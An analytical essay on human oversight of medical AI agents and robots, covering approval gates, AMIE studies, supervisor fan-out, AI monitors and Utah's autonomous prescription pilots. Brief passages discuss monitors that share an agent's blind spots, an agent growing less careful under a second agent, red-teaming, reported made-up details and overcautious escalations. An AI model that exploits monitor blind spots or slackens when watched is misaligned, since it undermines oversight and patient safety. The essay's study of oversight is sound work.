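A bigger problem than the lost time is that the tissue moves while the surgeon is deciding, so the robot's proposed movement no longer fits and the robot has to calculate a new one. If tissue moves at speed v and the robot can tolerate a position error e, approval has to arrive within e/v. Suppose the tissue moves at 5 millimetres a second with each breath and the tolerance is 1 millimetre. The surgeon then has 0.2 seconds to look at the image, judge the proposed movement and respond, which is too short for a considered decision.

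Approval therefore has to apply to a whole step or plan. Before cutting the gallbladder's duct, for example, the robot could hold still and display the duct, the clips and the proposed cutting line. The surgeon could accept the line, redraw it or reject it. Acceptance would cover only that cut and would lapse if the tissue shifted by more than a set distance, blood covered the camera or a few seconds passed. The fast controller could still make small corrections within those limits. The surgeon's phase key and the operator's interlock in the rabbit operations were a simple version of this.

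How much one approval can cover depends on how predictable the work is. A surgeon can reasonably approve a full milling plan for rigid bone before the robot starts. A plan for soft tissue may be out of date after the first cut, so approval needs to come closer to the irreversible steps.

A pause at a gate also gives the surgeon time to read the robot's reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that, to stay fast, the robot could show detailed reasoning only when its confidence is low or when the surgeon asks. This makes sense during continuous movement, but the surgeon would then get the least explanation when the model is confident and wrong, which is when they need it most. At a gate before an irreversible cut, the robot has already stopped, so it can show the evidence every time with little added delay.

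Between approval points, the surgeon can only watch and override. Even someone who insists on approval for every consequential step must therefore accept supervision rather than approval for the individual movements within it.

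## The view that agents should do the work under supervision

On this view, the agent should carry out a whole task, such as taking a patient's history and drafting a treatment plan, while a professional monitors it or reviews the result before it takes effect. The difference between this view and requiring approval of every consequential act is partly one of degree, since a physician may still sign off before the patient receives any treatment. But the agent does more between approvals, and more of what the physician knows about the case comes only from the agent.

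### The case for supervision

Skilled people are scarce. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a worsening shortage of primary care physicians in virtually every country, with rising burnout among those who remain. An agent could help a lot if it did an hour's work and then asked for ten minutes of a physician's time, but it would help little if it stopped for a physician at every step.

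Agents can also complete whole tasks, at least in tests. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports on AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations, which followed patient actors over several visits. Its treatment plans were non-inferior to those of primary care physicians, meaning no worse by more than a margin set beforehand. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, report that evaluators rated a newer video version on par with ten physicians across 100 scenarios with patient actors, and higher at guiding people through a physical examination. In robotics, SRT-H clipped and cut eight pig gallbladders without help.

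Less encouragingly, the best agent Liu and colleagues tested completed fewer than half of its long tasks on patient records. Such an agent could still be useful under supervision, but only if the supervisor can tell which tasks it failed.

Supporters also point out that medicine already works this way. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose and treat many conditions with less training than a physician. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes three arrangements for them. Some practise independently within a narrower range of work, some have a written agreement with a physician who may audit their charts or prescriptions, and some work under direct supervision. Physicians often sign off on a physician assistant's plan without repeating the examination.

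The comparison with trainees is fair up to a point. A supervisor gets to know a particular trainee's weaknesses, and the trainee's mistakes affect only that trainee's patients. Copies of one agent can make the same mistake in a thousand clinics on the same day, and a software update can change the agent's weaknesses overnight. On the other hand, a developer who finds a shared error can fix it everywhere at once, which isn't possible with trainees. The comparison supports having a supervisor, but a hospital can't use it to work out how much time the supervisor needs for each case.

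### An agent that takes the history but gives no advice

Vedadi and colleagues built a version of AMIE around this kind of supervision, called guardrailed AMIE. It may ask a patient anything relevant, but it may not give "individualized medical advice", which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. The process has four steps:

1. One agent interviews the patient by text. It takes a general history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to decide between them. Then it summarises what it has heard and invites corrections.
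2. A second agent checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it. If it finds any, it rewrites the reply, with at most three attempts.
3. A third agent writes up the case in a standard format called a SOAP note, which covers what the patient reports, measurements and test results, the assessment, and the plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and what to do next.
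4. A physician reviews the case in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which shows the transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

Ten physicians helped design the cockpit. They all wanted the SOAP format and easy access to the transcript, which lets a reviewer check the agent's summary against what the patient wrote.

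The physician doesn't have to be present while the patient is talking. This is the main practical difference from stricter arrangements such as Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan, where a general practitioner must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Vedadi and colleagues argue that such systems can grow only if there are enough clinicians to watch them.

The researchers tested their design in 60 scenarios played by patient actors. Each actor played the same scenario three times: with guardrailed AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice, write a SOAP note and draft a message. More experienced physicians then reviewed each case in the cockpit without knowing who had taken the history, and a separate panel of 19 physicians rated the results.

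| Result | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations with no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first, as judged by an AI rater | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer agreed to send the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Favourable rating for the case as a whole, after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

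AMIE's lead over the clinicians is probably the least informative result. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and to tell patients what they think, so interviewing someone by text while withholding every opinion was a strange task for them, and they had no training in it. Vedadi and colleagues say the study likely underestimates clinicians. They included the two groups to give context for AMIE's scores, they say, not to measure how well such clinicians work in practice. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the research.

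The guardrail worked well. Raters found no case in which AMIE definitely gave individual advice, though one borderline reply suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. What counts as advice is partly a matter of opinion, however. When three raters labelled earlier AMIE conversations turn by turn, they agreed only 80% of the time.

The guardrail could also be dangerous if applied literally. "Go to the emergency department now" is a recommendation tailored to the patient, so a system that blocks all such recommendations would leave someone with crushing chest pain waiting for a physician to read the note. A hospital using this design would need an explicit exception for emergencies.

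### What the reviewing physicians added

Reviewing one of AMIE's cases took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. The saving might be smaller in an ordinary clinic, because the two figures come from different studies and physicians type more slowly than they talk. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. Physicians interviewed afterwards found the editing mentally demanding.

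*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* provides some evidence of time savings with real patients, from a randomized trial in China with 2,069 patients in the analysis. In one group, patients spoke with a chatbot called PreA for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist, who received its report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, 29% less than the 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it, though even those consultations were very short. The specialists still saw every patient, so the trial is better evidence for delegating history-taking than for having specialists review finished cases.

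The reviewers' edits in the AMIE study are more troubling for this view. They improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and lowered it in 21.7%. The independent panel judged that reviewers had not edited the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Edits did improve AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, and reviewers consistently corrected details that the agent had made up. In one such error, AMIE missed that a patient had pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

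Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. A very good draft is easier to worsen than to improve. The reviewers had no special training, and nobody had told them whether the imagined patient was in an emergency department or an ordinary clinic. They could only send the message or request a follow-up, though some wanted to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. These explanations are reasonable, and a better cockpit might well produce better reviews. But the result is still awkward for supporters of supervision, because it kept a physician accountable for each decision without reliably improving it.

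### A hundred patients in Boston

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. The patients had booked urgent care appointments, and clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat. This version of AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses and presented them as things to discuss with their clinician.

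A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused the patient serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to stop. After the chat, the same physician talked with the patient and corrected any errors. The clinician who would see the patient then received the transcript and a summary.

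One hundred patients completed a chat, and 98 of them attended their appointment. No supervisor had to stop a conversation. Eight weeks later, three physicians searched the patients' records to establish the final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 88 of the 98 cases (90%), among the first three in 73, and at the top in 55.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians', without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. This is unsurprising, because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the full record, while AMIE had only the chat. Many of the clinicians had also read AMIE's transcript, so the comparison is partly between AMIE and clinicians it had helped.

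Clinicians completed surveys for 60 of the visits, and for 16 they reported that they had no chance to read AMIE's material beforehand. In the other 44, they found it helpful 75% of the time, and 57% of the time they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. Patients became more positive about AI after using the system, but fewer than half felt it was honest or would keep their information confidential.

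*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in that journal in October 2026. The study had no safety stops, but there were still things to correct. The earlier preprint describes three occasions when a supervisor added information, such as advice on when to seek emergency care. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which covers the Lancet version, reports one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification.

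One hundred patients are too few to reveal uncommon dangers. If 3% of all conversations needed stopping, a study of this size would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. At that rate, the 1,452 urgent care visits that the practice scheduled during the study would include more than 40 such conversations. The count would also leave out any problem that a supervisor overlooked.

The patients were also a selected group, because the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their main language or lacked a computer. No participant needed emergency care, so the study could not test whether AMIE would recognise an emergency. Patients knew that someone was watching, which may have made them behave differently. Halfway through, the team switched AMIE to a smaller and faster model because replies had become too slow, so the 100 chats did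 not all test the same system.

Every patient in the study used AMIE. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether AMIE made appointments shorter, improved diagnoses or left patients healthier than usual care would have. It can't show a saving in labour either, because each chat occupied a physician who did nothing else during it. This is a sensible way to begin testing a medical agent, but a clinic short of physicians could not keep doing this.

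A randomized trial could answer some of these questions, and Google has one under way. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it with Included Health, a US healthcare company, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* in February 2026. They planned to recruit consenting patients across the country and compare the AI with standard clinical practice, once an ethics board had approved the study. Google Research has since described the study as approved, and Palepu and Schaekermann called it ongoing in August 2026. Its results will be the first good evidence on whether patients do better or worse when AMIE is used in their care. The trial may also miss rare harms. A trial needs about 3,000 patients using the AI to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that affects one patient in 1,000.

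### How many machines one person can supervise

Supervision can relieve a shortage only if one person supervises several agents. The undersea robots that Sheridan and Verplank studied in the 1970s worked alone for short periods between instructions. A person at a remote console could use those periods to attend to other robots.

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the "fan-out", and estimate it as

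fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. Suppose a hospital has robots that deliver medicines and linen. Each works for 27 minutes, then needs three minutes of help, perhaps because a bed is blocking the corridor. The fan-out, or the number of robots one person can supervise, is (27 + 3) / 3 = 10. The supervisor helps each robot in turn and returns to the first just as its 27 minutes run out.

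This only works if the robots ask for help one after another, and real robots don't take turns. If each of the ten needs help a tenth of the time, independently of the others, then two or more need it at once about 26% of the time. Those that wait also fall behind schedule. If both times vary randomly around their averages (following an exponential distribution), a standard queueing calculation gives the following results:

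| | Ten robots, perfectly staggered | Ten robots, random calls | Five robots, random calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for help | None | 6 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Share of time each robot is working | 90% | 75% | 86% |
| Share of time the supervisor is busy | 100% | 83% | 48% |

When calls come at random, the supervisor of ten robots is idle 17% of the time, yet the robots still wait six minutes on average. A manager who looked only at how busy the supervisor was might add an eleventh robot and make the waits longer. If a single fault, such as a lift breaking down, makes all ten robots call at once, the last one waits 27 minutes.

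The formula also makes it easy to underestimate interaction time. A supervisor who switches to a new robot first has to work out where it is and what it was trying to do. If that takes two minutes on top of the three minutes of help, the fan-out drops from 10 to 6.4. Better robots don't necessarily raise the fan-out much. Suppose an improved robot works alone for 57 minutes, but its remaining problems are stranger and take six minutes to resolve. The fan-out is then 10.5, hardly more than the original 10. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted, since automation removes the easy problems and leaves the person with the hard ones.

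How much a wait matters depends on the robot's task. A delivery robot can park by the wall for six minutes, but a surgical robot gripping a bleeding vessel cannot wait that long. When a surgeon has to watch continuously, the neglect time is zero and the formula gives a fan-out of one. In the rabbit operations, the surgeon had to signal each phase of a run that lasted 15 to 34 seconds, which left no useful time for a second patient. Remote supervision of several machines therefore suits transport, cleaning and similar work much better than surgery, at least with present robots.

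### The physician's review queue

Software agents can interview any number of patients at once, so the limit is how quickly physicians can review the cases. If a full text consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes 40% less time, as in the AMIE study, each review takes 12 minutes and a physician can handle five patients an hour instead of three. Seeing two-thirds more patients would make a real difference to a clinic with a long waiting list, but it is far less than the tenfold gain that seemed possible in the robot example.

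Simultaneous arrivals also cause delays here. Suppose cases arrive at random and review times vary randomly around an average of 12 minutes. If four cases arrive per hour, each waits an average of 48 minutes before the physician opens it. At four and a half per hour, the average wait is 108 minutes. The physician would still be free for a tenth of the day, but only when no cases were waiting. Pooling the queues of several physicians would help, because any free physician could take the next case.

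Most patients with a question about a rash can safely wait an hour, but a patient with a possible stroke cannot. Putting urgent cases first would help, but the agent usually judges which cases are urgent. If it fails to recognise a stroke, it writes a reassuring note and also sends the case to the back of the queue. A study by Vedadi and colleagues shows how this might happen: one of AMIE's notes did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. A fixed rule that alerts someone whenever a patient mentions certain symptoms would be cruder than the agent's judgement, but it wouldn't fail for the same reasons. The agent can also defer to a person when it is uncertain, though this only helps if it can detect its own uncertainty.

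Physicians may also be tempted to read faster as the queue grows. The 12-minute review is useful only if they still spend 12 minutes on it at the end of a busy afternoon, which is a good reason to adopt the EDPS's suggestion of a maximum workload per shift.

### When the supervisor is another AI

A second AI can read every case as it arrives, without the boredom that affects human reviewers. In Guardrailed AMIE, a second agent already checks whether each reply contains advice, but not whether it is medically sound. Polaris, from the company Hippocratic AI, has a dedicated agent that monitors conversations with patients for safety problems. Polaris handles fairly low-risk jobs, such as following up with people after they leave hospital.

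The ADVOCATE program is more ambitious. It is run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds high-risk medical research, and aims to develop an agent that helps care for people with heart disease and a separate supervisory agent that monitors the first. If the supervisor is a separate product, a hospital could use it to monitor agents from several companies, and the supervisor's developer would have less reason to overlook those agents' faults.

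Supervised agents could save physicians much of their review time. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and gets ten wrong. A supervisory agent flags eight of those ten, along with 5% of the correct cases. A physician then has about 58 cases to review instead of 1,000. At 12 minutes each, that takes under 12 hours instead of 200. The two errors that the supervisory agent missed reach patients without human review.

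The supervisor's usefulness depends largely on how often the two agents miss the same things. If both run on the same underlying model, or were trained on similar data, they may share a misconception about a drug, and the supervisor will then approve the errors it should catch. In Ghafouri's experiment, most of the models tested missed values that an agent had misreported, even when they were given the evidence. A developer therefore has to test the supervisor on the errors this particular agent makes, and not rely on a good average score on someone else's collection of errors.

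Adding a second agent might also make the first one less careful. This would resemble what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a group does less because somebody else could act.

If AI agents can behave this way too, that is a reason to give one of them the explicit job of supervising, as ADVOCATE does, instead of having several agents casually check one another, and to test the agents together. A clinical agent that always looks up kidney function when working alone might skip this step once another agent is there to catch the omission, and separate tests of the two would not reveal it.

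Physicians may relax in the same way when they know that an AI has already screened their cases. When the AI also decides which cases a physician sees, no human supervises the rest. In the example above, 942 of the 1,000 patients would receive care that no professional had checked. That may be a good arrangement if the agents are reliable enough, but its supporters need to defend it as autonomy without case review for those patients.

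## The view that some bounded tasks need no professional in each case

Supporters of this view would let an agent complete narrow, frequent and measurable tasks without a professional reviewing each case. They argue that reviewing every case adds delay and cost while catching few errors, and that safety can come instead from a strict operating envelope, escalation (passing unusual cases to a person) and audits of completed cases.

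If an agent gets only one prescription renewal in 1,000 seriously wrong, and physicians take a minute to review each renewal and catch half of these errors, they spend about 33 hours for each error they stop. They might prevent more harm by spending that time on the patients the agent flagged as unusual.

### Eye screening since 2018

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, has the longest record. Early treatment can save a patient's sight, but the disease often causes no symptoms at first, and many people with diabetes skip the recommended eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images.

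A staff member at a primary care clinic photographs both eyes. If the software finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist, and if not, it recommends another screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result. The authorization covered adults aged 22 or over with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It excluded pregnant patients, because the disease can progress quickly in pregnancy.

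The trial behind the authorization enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 whose results the researchers could analyse, the software detected 173 of 198 cases of more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people (90%). Specialist readers had used more detailed images to determine who had the disease, so the trial measured whether the software found it rather than whether the software agreed with a patient's own doctor.

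A test that misses one case in eight can still find more disease than specialists do, because many patients would otherwise have no examination at all. If half of patients see an eye specialist, even perfect specialists find only half of the cases, while a test that reaches everyone finds 87%. The patients it flags must still see a specialist, though. If only 64% of them do, about 56% of people with the disease see one, and most of the test's advantage is lost.

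The 64% comes from a randomized trial at Johns Hopkins, published in 2024, with 164 people aged 8 to 21. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way were examined within six months. In another randomized trial, at a clinic in Bangladesh, eye specialists saw about 40% more patients per hour when the AI screened patients first. Both results favour autonomous screening, but neither trial measured whether more patients kept their sight.

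### How Utah renews prescriptions

An eye-screening result only determines whether a patient sees a specialist or returns in a year, whereas a prescription gives the patient a drug. Utah is testing whether an agent can prescribe alone. A 2024 state law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive certain rules so that companies can test AI products under supervision. The office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

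The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which includes the company's safety protocol, sets out the process:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software matches the name and drug, then checks Surescripts, a national prescription database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
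3. The AI asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
4. If clinical guidelines support renewal, the AI sends a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it goes to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. The AI may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

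The agreement lists 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the presence of levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests, and metformin, whose safe dose depends on kidney function. The memo itself says that Surescripts does not reliably provide kidney and thyroid test results.

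In the earlier example of the patient whose kidneys weakened during metformin treatment, Surescripts would show that the patient collected the tablets, but it would not show the new kidney result. If the patient hasn't heard about the result either, they could answer every question honestly and still receive the old dose.

### Is it 250 patients or 250 per drug class?

The pilot uses staged release, in which human review decreases as evidence accumulates. Under the agreement, physicians review renewals before they reach the pharmacy for the first 250 patients in total. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that drew on Politico's reporting, gave a much higher number for the first stage, describing physicians as reviewing the first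 250 prescriptions in each class of medication.

The list divides its drugs into nine classes, so a requirement of 250 per class would have meant 2,250 reviews, instead of 250, before any drug could go out without a physician's check. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is only 1.3 patients per drug. Five of the drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients requested all the drugs equally often, physicians would check only six or seven patients in that class before the first stage could end.

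Besides reaching 250, the company must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the stage ends, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). But the agreement sets no pass mark, even for the rate at which physicians agree with the AI, which it lists as a benchmark.

It is also unclear how many cases are reviewed in the second stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published seven months into the pilot, describes a check of 10% of cases at that stage instead of the planned 100%. The state can amend the protocol in writing, but such a change would remove nine-tenths of the planned reviews, so it ought to be public.

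### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the rest. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician then reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and at least one of the two approved 97% of all recommended renewals.

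For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second approved | 43 |
| Neither physician approved on the information available | 22 |
| AI escalated and the physician agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated and the physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

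The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. The second physician would probably have questioned some of the other 655 if they had read them. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the state knew of no serious safety incident after about three months. Where the AI and physicians disagreed, the company rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". This is reassuring about the pilot so far, but it shows little about what the AI would do alone, because a physician had to authorize every prescription. The pilot was still in its first stage in August.

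The same update mentions a red-teaming exercise in which outsiders tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The state believes that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. But the AI relies heavily on what patients tell it, and some will lie to get a drug, so testing how it handles typical users is not enough.

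### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review n cases and find no serious errors. The usual 95% upper bound on the true error rate is the value p at which a clean run of n cases would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is close to 3/n. The stages of Utah's pilots therefore allow the following conclusions, at best:

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate |
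|---|---|
| 100 | 3%, or 1 in 34 |
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 84 |
| 500 | 0.6%, or 1 in 167 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 418 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

So even if all of Doctronic's first 250 renewals were faultless, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 12 in every 1,000. A faultless second stage would lower that upper limit to between two and three. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error, which is more than both stages combined.

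These limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only half, the upper limit on the true error rate after 250 apparently clean cases is about 2.4%. The reviewed cases must also resemble later ones. Reviewers would learn little about blood thinners from a thousand renewals of cholesterol tablets. A hospital that wanted the same assurance for each class of drug would therefore need about 3,000 cases in each.

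Sampling in the third stage has limits too. Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals in a month and ten contain a serious error. A random 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of them. Over a year the audit would almost certainly find some, but by then about 120 patients would have received a faulty renewal. Auditors could catch more errors by sampling riskier drugs and older patients more heavily.

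Doctronic's application to the state relied on an earlier comparison, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. The plans disagreed in four consultations, and the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1.8%. The top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases, so in at least 91 consultations the AI and the clinician disagreed about the most likely illness but their treatment plans were counted as matching. Different illnesses can need the same treatment, but this also suggests a fairly loose definition of a match. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so even a perfect score there would not show that the AI can safely renew a drug someone has taken for years.

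### Agreement with physicians and patient outcomes

A reviewing physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong. In Utah, the reviewers judged whether renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about fainting, the physician might approve a blood-pressure drug that was making the patient faint, and the case would count as a success. A disagreement may also involve no harm, as when a physician asks for a blood test that turns out to be normal.

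The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a good sign, but agreement rates can show only so much because physicians disagree with one another. If two careful physicians disagree about one renewal in 11, a system cannot reach 99% agreement with both, though it might with reviewers who approve nearly everything.

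To find out whether patients benefit, the state would have to compare patients offered AI renewals with similar patients who were not. It could count days without medication, hospital admissions and drug reactions in both groups, and track blood pressure in patients who take drugs for it. The state plans to collect some outcome data, mostly in later stages, and said in its early update that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

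The benefit could be large. According to the May memo, researchers have associated failure to take prescribed medicines with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who cannot afford the medicine. An AI that renews prescriptions would help only some of these people, so the 125,000 is not an estimate of the lives it could save.

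### What physicians object to

In April 2026, 11 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses, and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

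Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, pointed out in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient renewing a prescription may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then has to decide whether the drug is the cause. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) noted that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the AI cannot. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that medicine also involves "judgment, context, and accountability".

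The state refused to suspend the pilot. It stressed to the board that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the AI had to screen for side effects and interactions, and that the state could cancel the agreement if the company missed safety benchmarks. But physicians review every renewal only in the first stage, and the board was mainly worried about what happens once they stop.

The memo from May makes a better case, arguing that the fair comparison is with how renewals happen in practice. In many clinics, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of each. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, so for some of them the alternative may be running out of tablets.

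This is a strong reply, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy admits that there is limited precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals. It also concedes that the comparison with pharmacists and emergency departments is incomplete, because staff there can see the patient or may know them. It adds that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

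The memo considers three policies on medical records:

- Require access to the patient's records, or else a free video appointment with a clinician.
- Recommend one or the other, and record the reasons of patients who decline.
- Leave the pilot as it is.

It recommends the second, partly because a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor and partly because physicians still review every renewal in the first stage. The case for requiring records becomes stronger once that review ends, so the state should reconsider the question before the second stage.

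The criticism did change the operating limits. The memo proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, and the state's presentation confirms that one drug has been removed. For the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the memo proposed asking about bleeding before each renewal and sending any worrying answer to a physician. It also proposed requiring current lab results, a physician visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, which makes the body lose salt and water, it proposed requiring a recent blood test and a visit at 90 days.

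These rules are sensible and answer some of the objections directly. But it is hard to set the limits correctly the first time. Clinicians had reviewed the original list before launch, and flecainide was still on it. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The company's most sweeping reply is weaker. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico, as Becker's Hospital Review reports, that the AI performs more checks than a typical visit includes and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The first claim may well be true, since software can be set to ask about allergies every time, but nothing in the published results supports the second.

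Another risk is that the system changes after it passes its tests. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor alters an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, and Pavelle hopes to add more drugs later. Fewer needless escalations would help patients, but a less cautious AI may also renew prescriptions it would previously have escalated. The company should then have to repeat at least some of the reviews, because the earlier results came from a different version of the system.

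### Psychiatric refills and first prescriptions for acne

Later pilots in Utah are narrower in scope. One, with the psychiatry clinic Legion Health, covers only refills for stable patients taking drugs such as common antidepressants. It excludes antipsychotics and controlled substances, including benzodiazepines. Any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy is referred to a clinician immediately.

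Legion also has explicit pass marks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows nine. Neither Doctronic's 91% nor its 97% would pass the first test, though the two pilots cover different patients and the state may count disagreements differently. It is odd that Doctronic's pilot, which covers a wider range of drugs, has no published threshold.

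A clear threshold is valuable, but 250 cases are too few to enforce it precisely. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first test about one time in eight. It would be much less likely to pass the second, which is a good reason to have both.

In September 2026, the state's pilots expanded to first prescriptions, this time for acne and with Nolla Health rather than Doctronic. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app that examines photographs of an adult's face and answers to set questions, then selects from treatments approved in advance. The app can prescribe only creams and other products applied to the skin, and it does not treat severe acne.

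A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the cases daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases.

How much harm an error could do seems a better guide to where autonomy is acceptable than whether the prescription is new. Starting a treatment also requires the AI to recognise the condition, but a mistaken acne cream will usually do much less damage than a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner. The mistake with the cream is also easier to notice, because the patient can see the skin.

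Legal scholar Sara Gerke asks whether such a system needs FDA authorization in addition to a state waiver. Even so, two more Utah pilots, one for routine refills and one for pelvic-floor exercise plans, had approval by October but had not begun. The state's presentation to the medical board mentions about 40 further proposals.

### Which robots meet the same conditions

Some robots already work without anyone watching each action. The best candidates for this work within limits enforced by something other than the learned model, can stop safely, and make errors that somebody soon notices.

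| Task | What enforces the envelope | If the agent stops | When an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a long-term drug | Drug list, database check and questions | A physician takes over, but tablets may run out | Days to years later |
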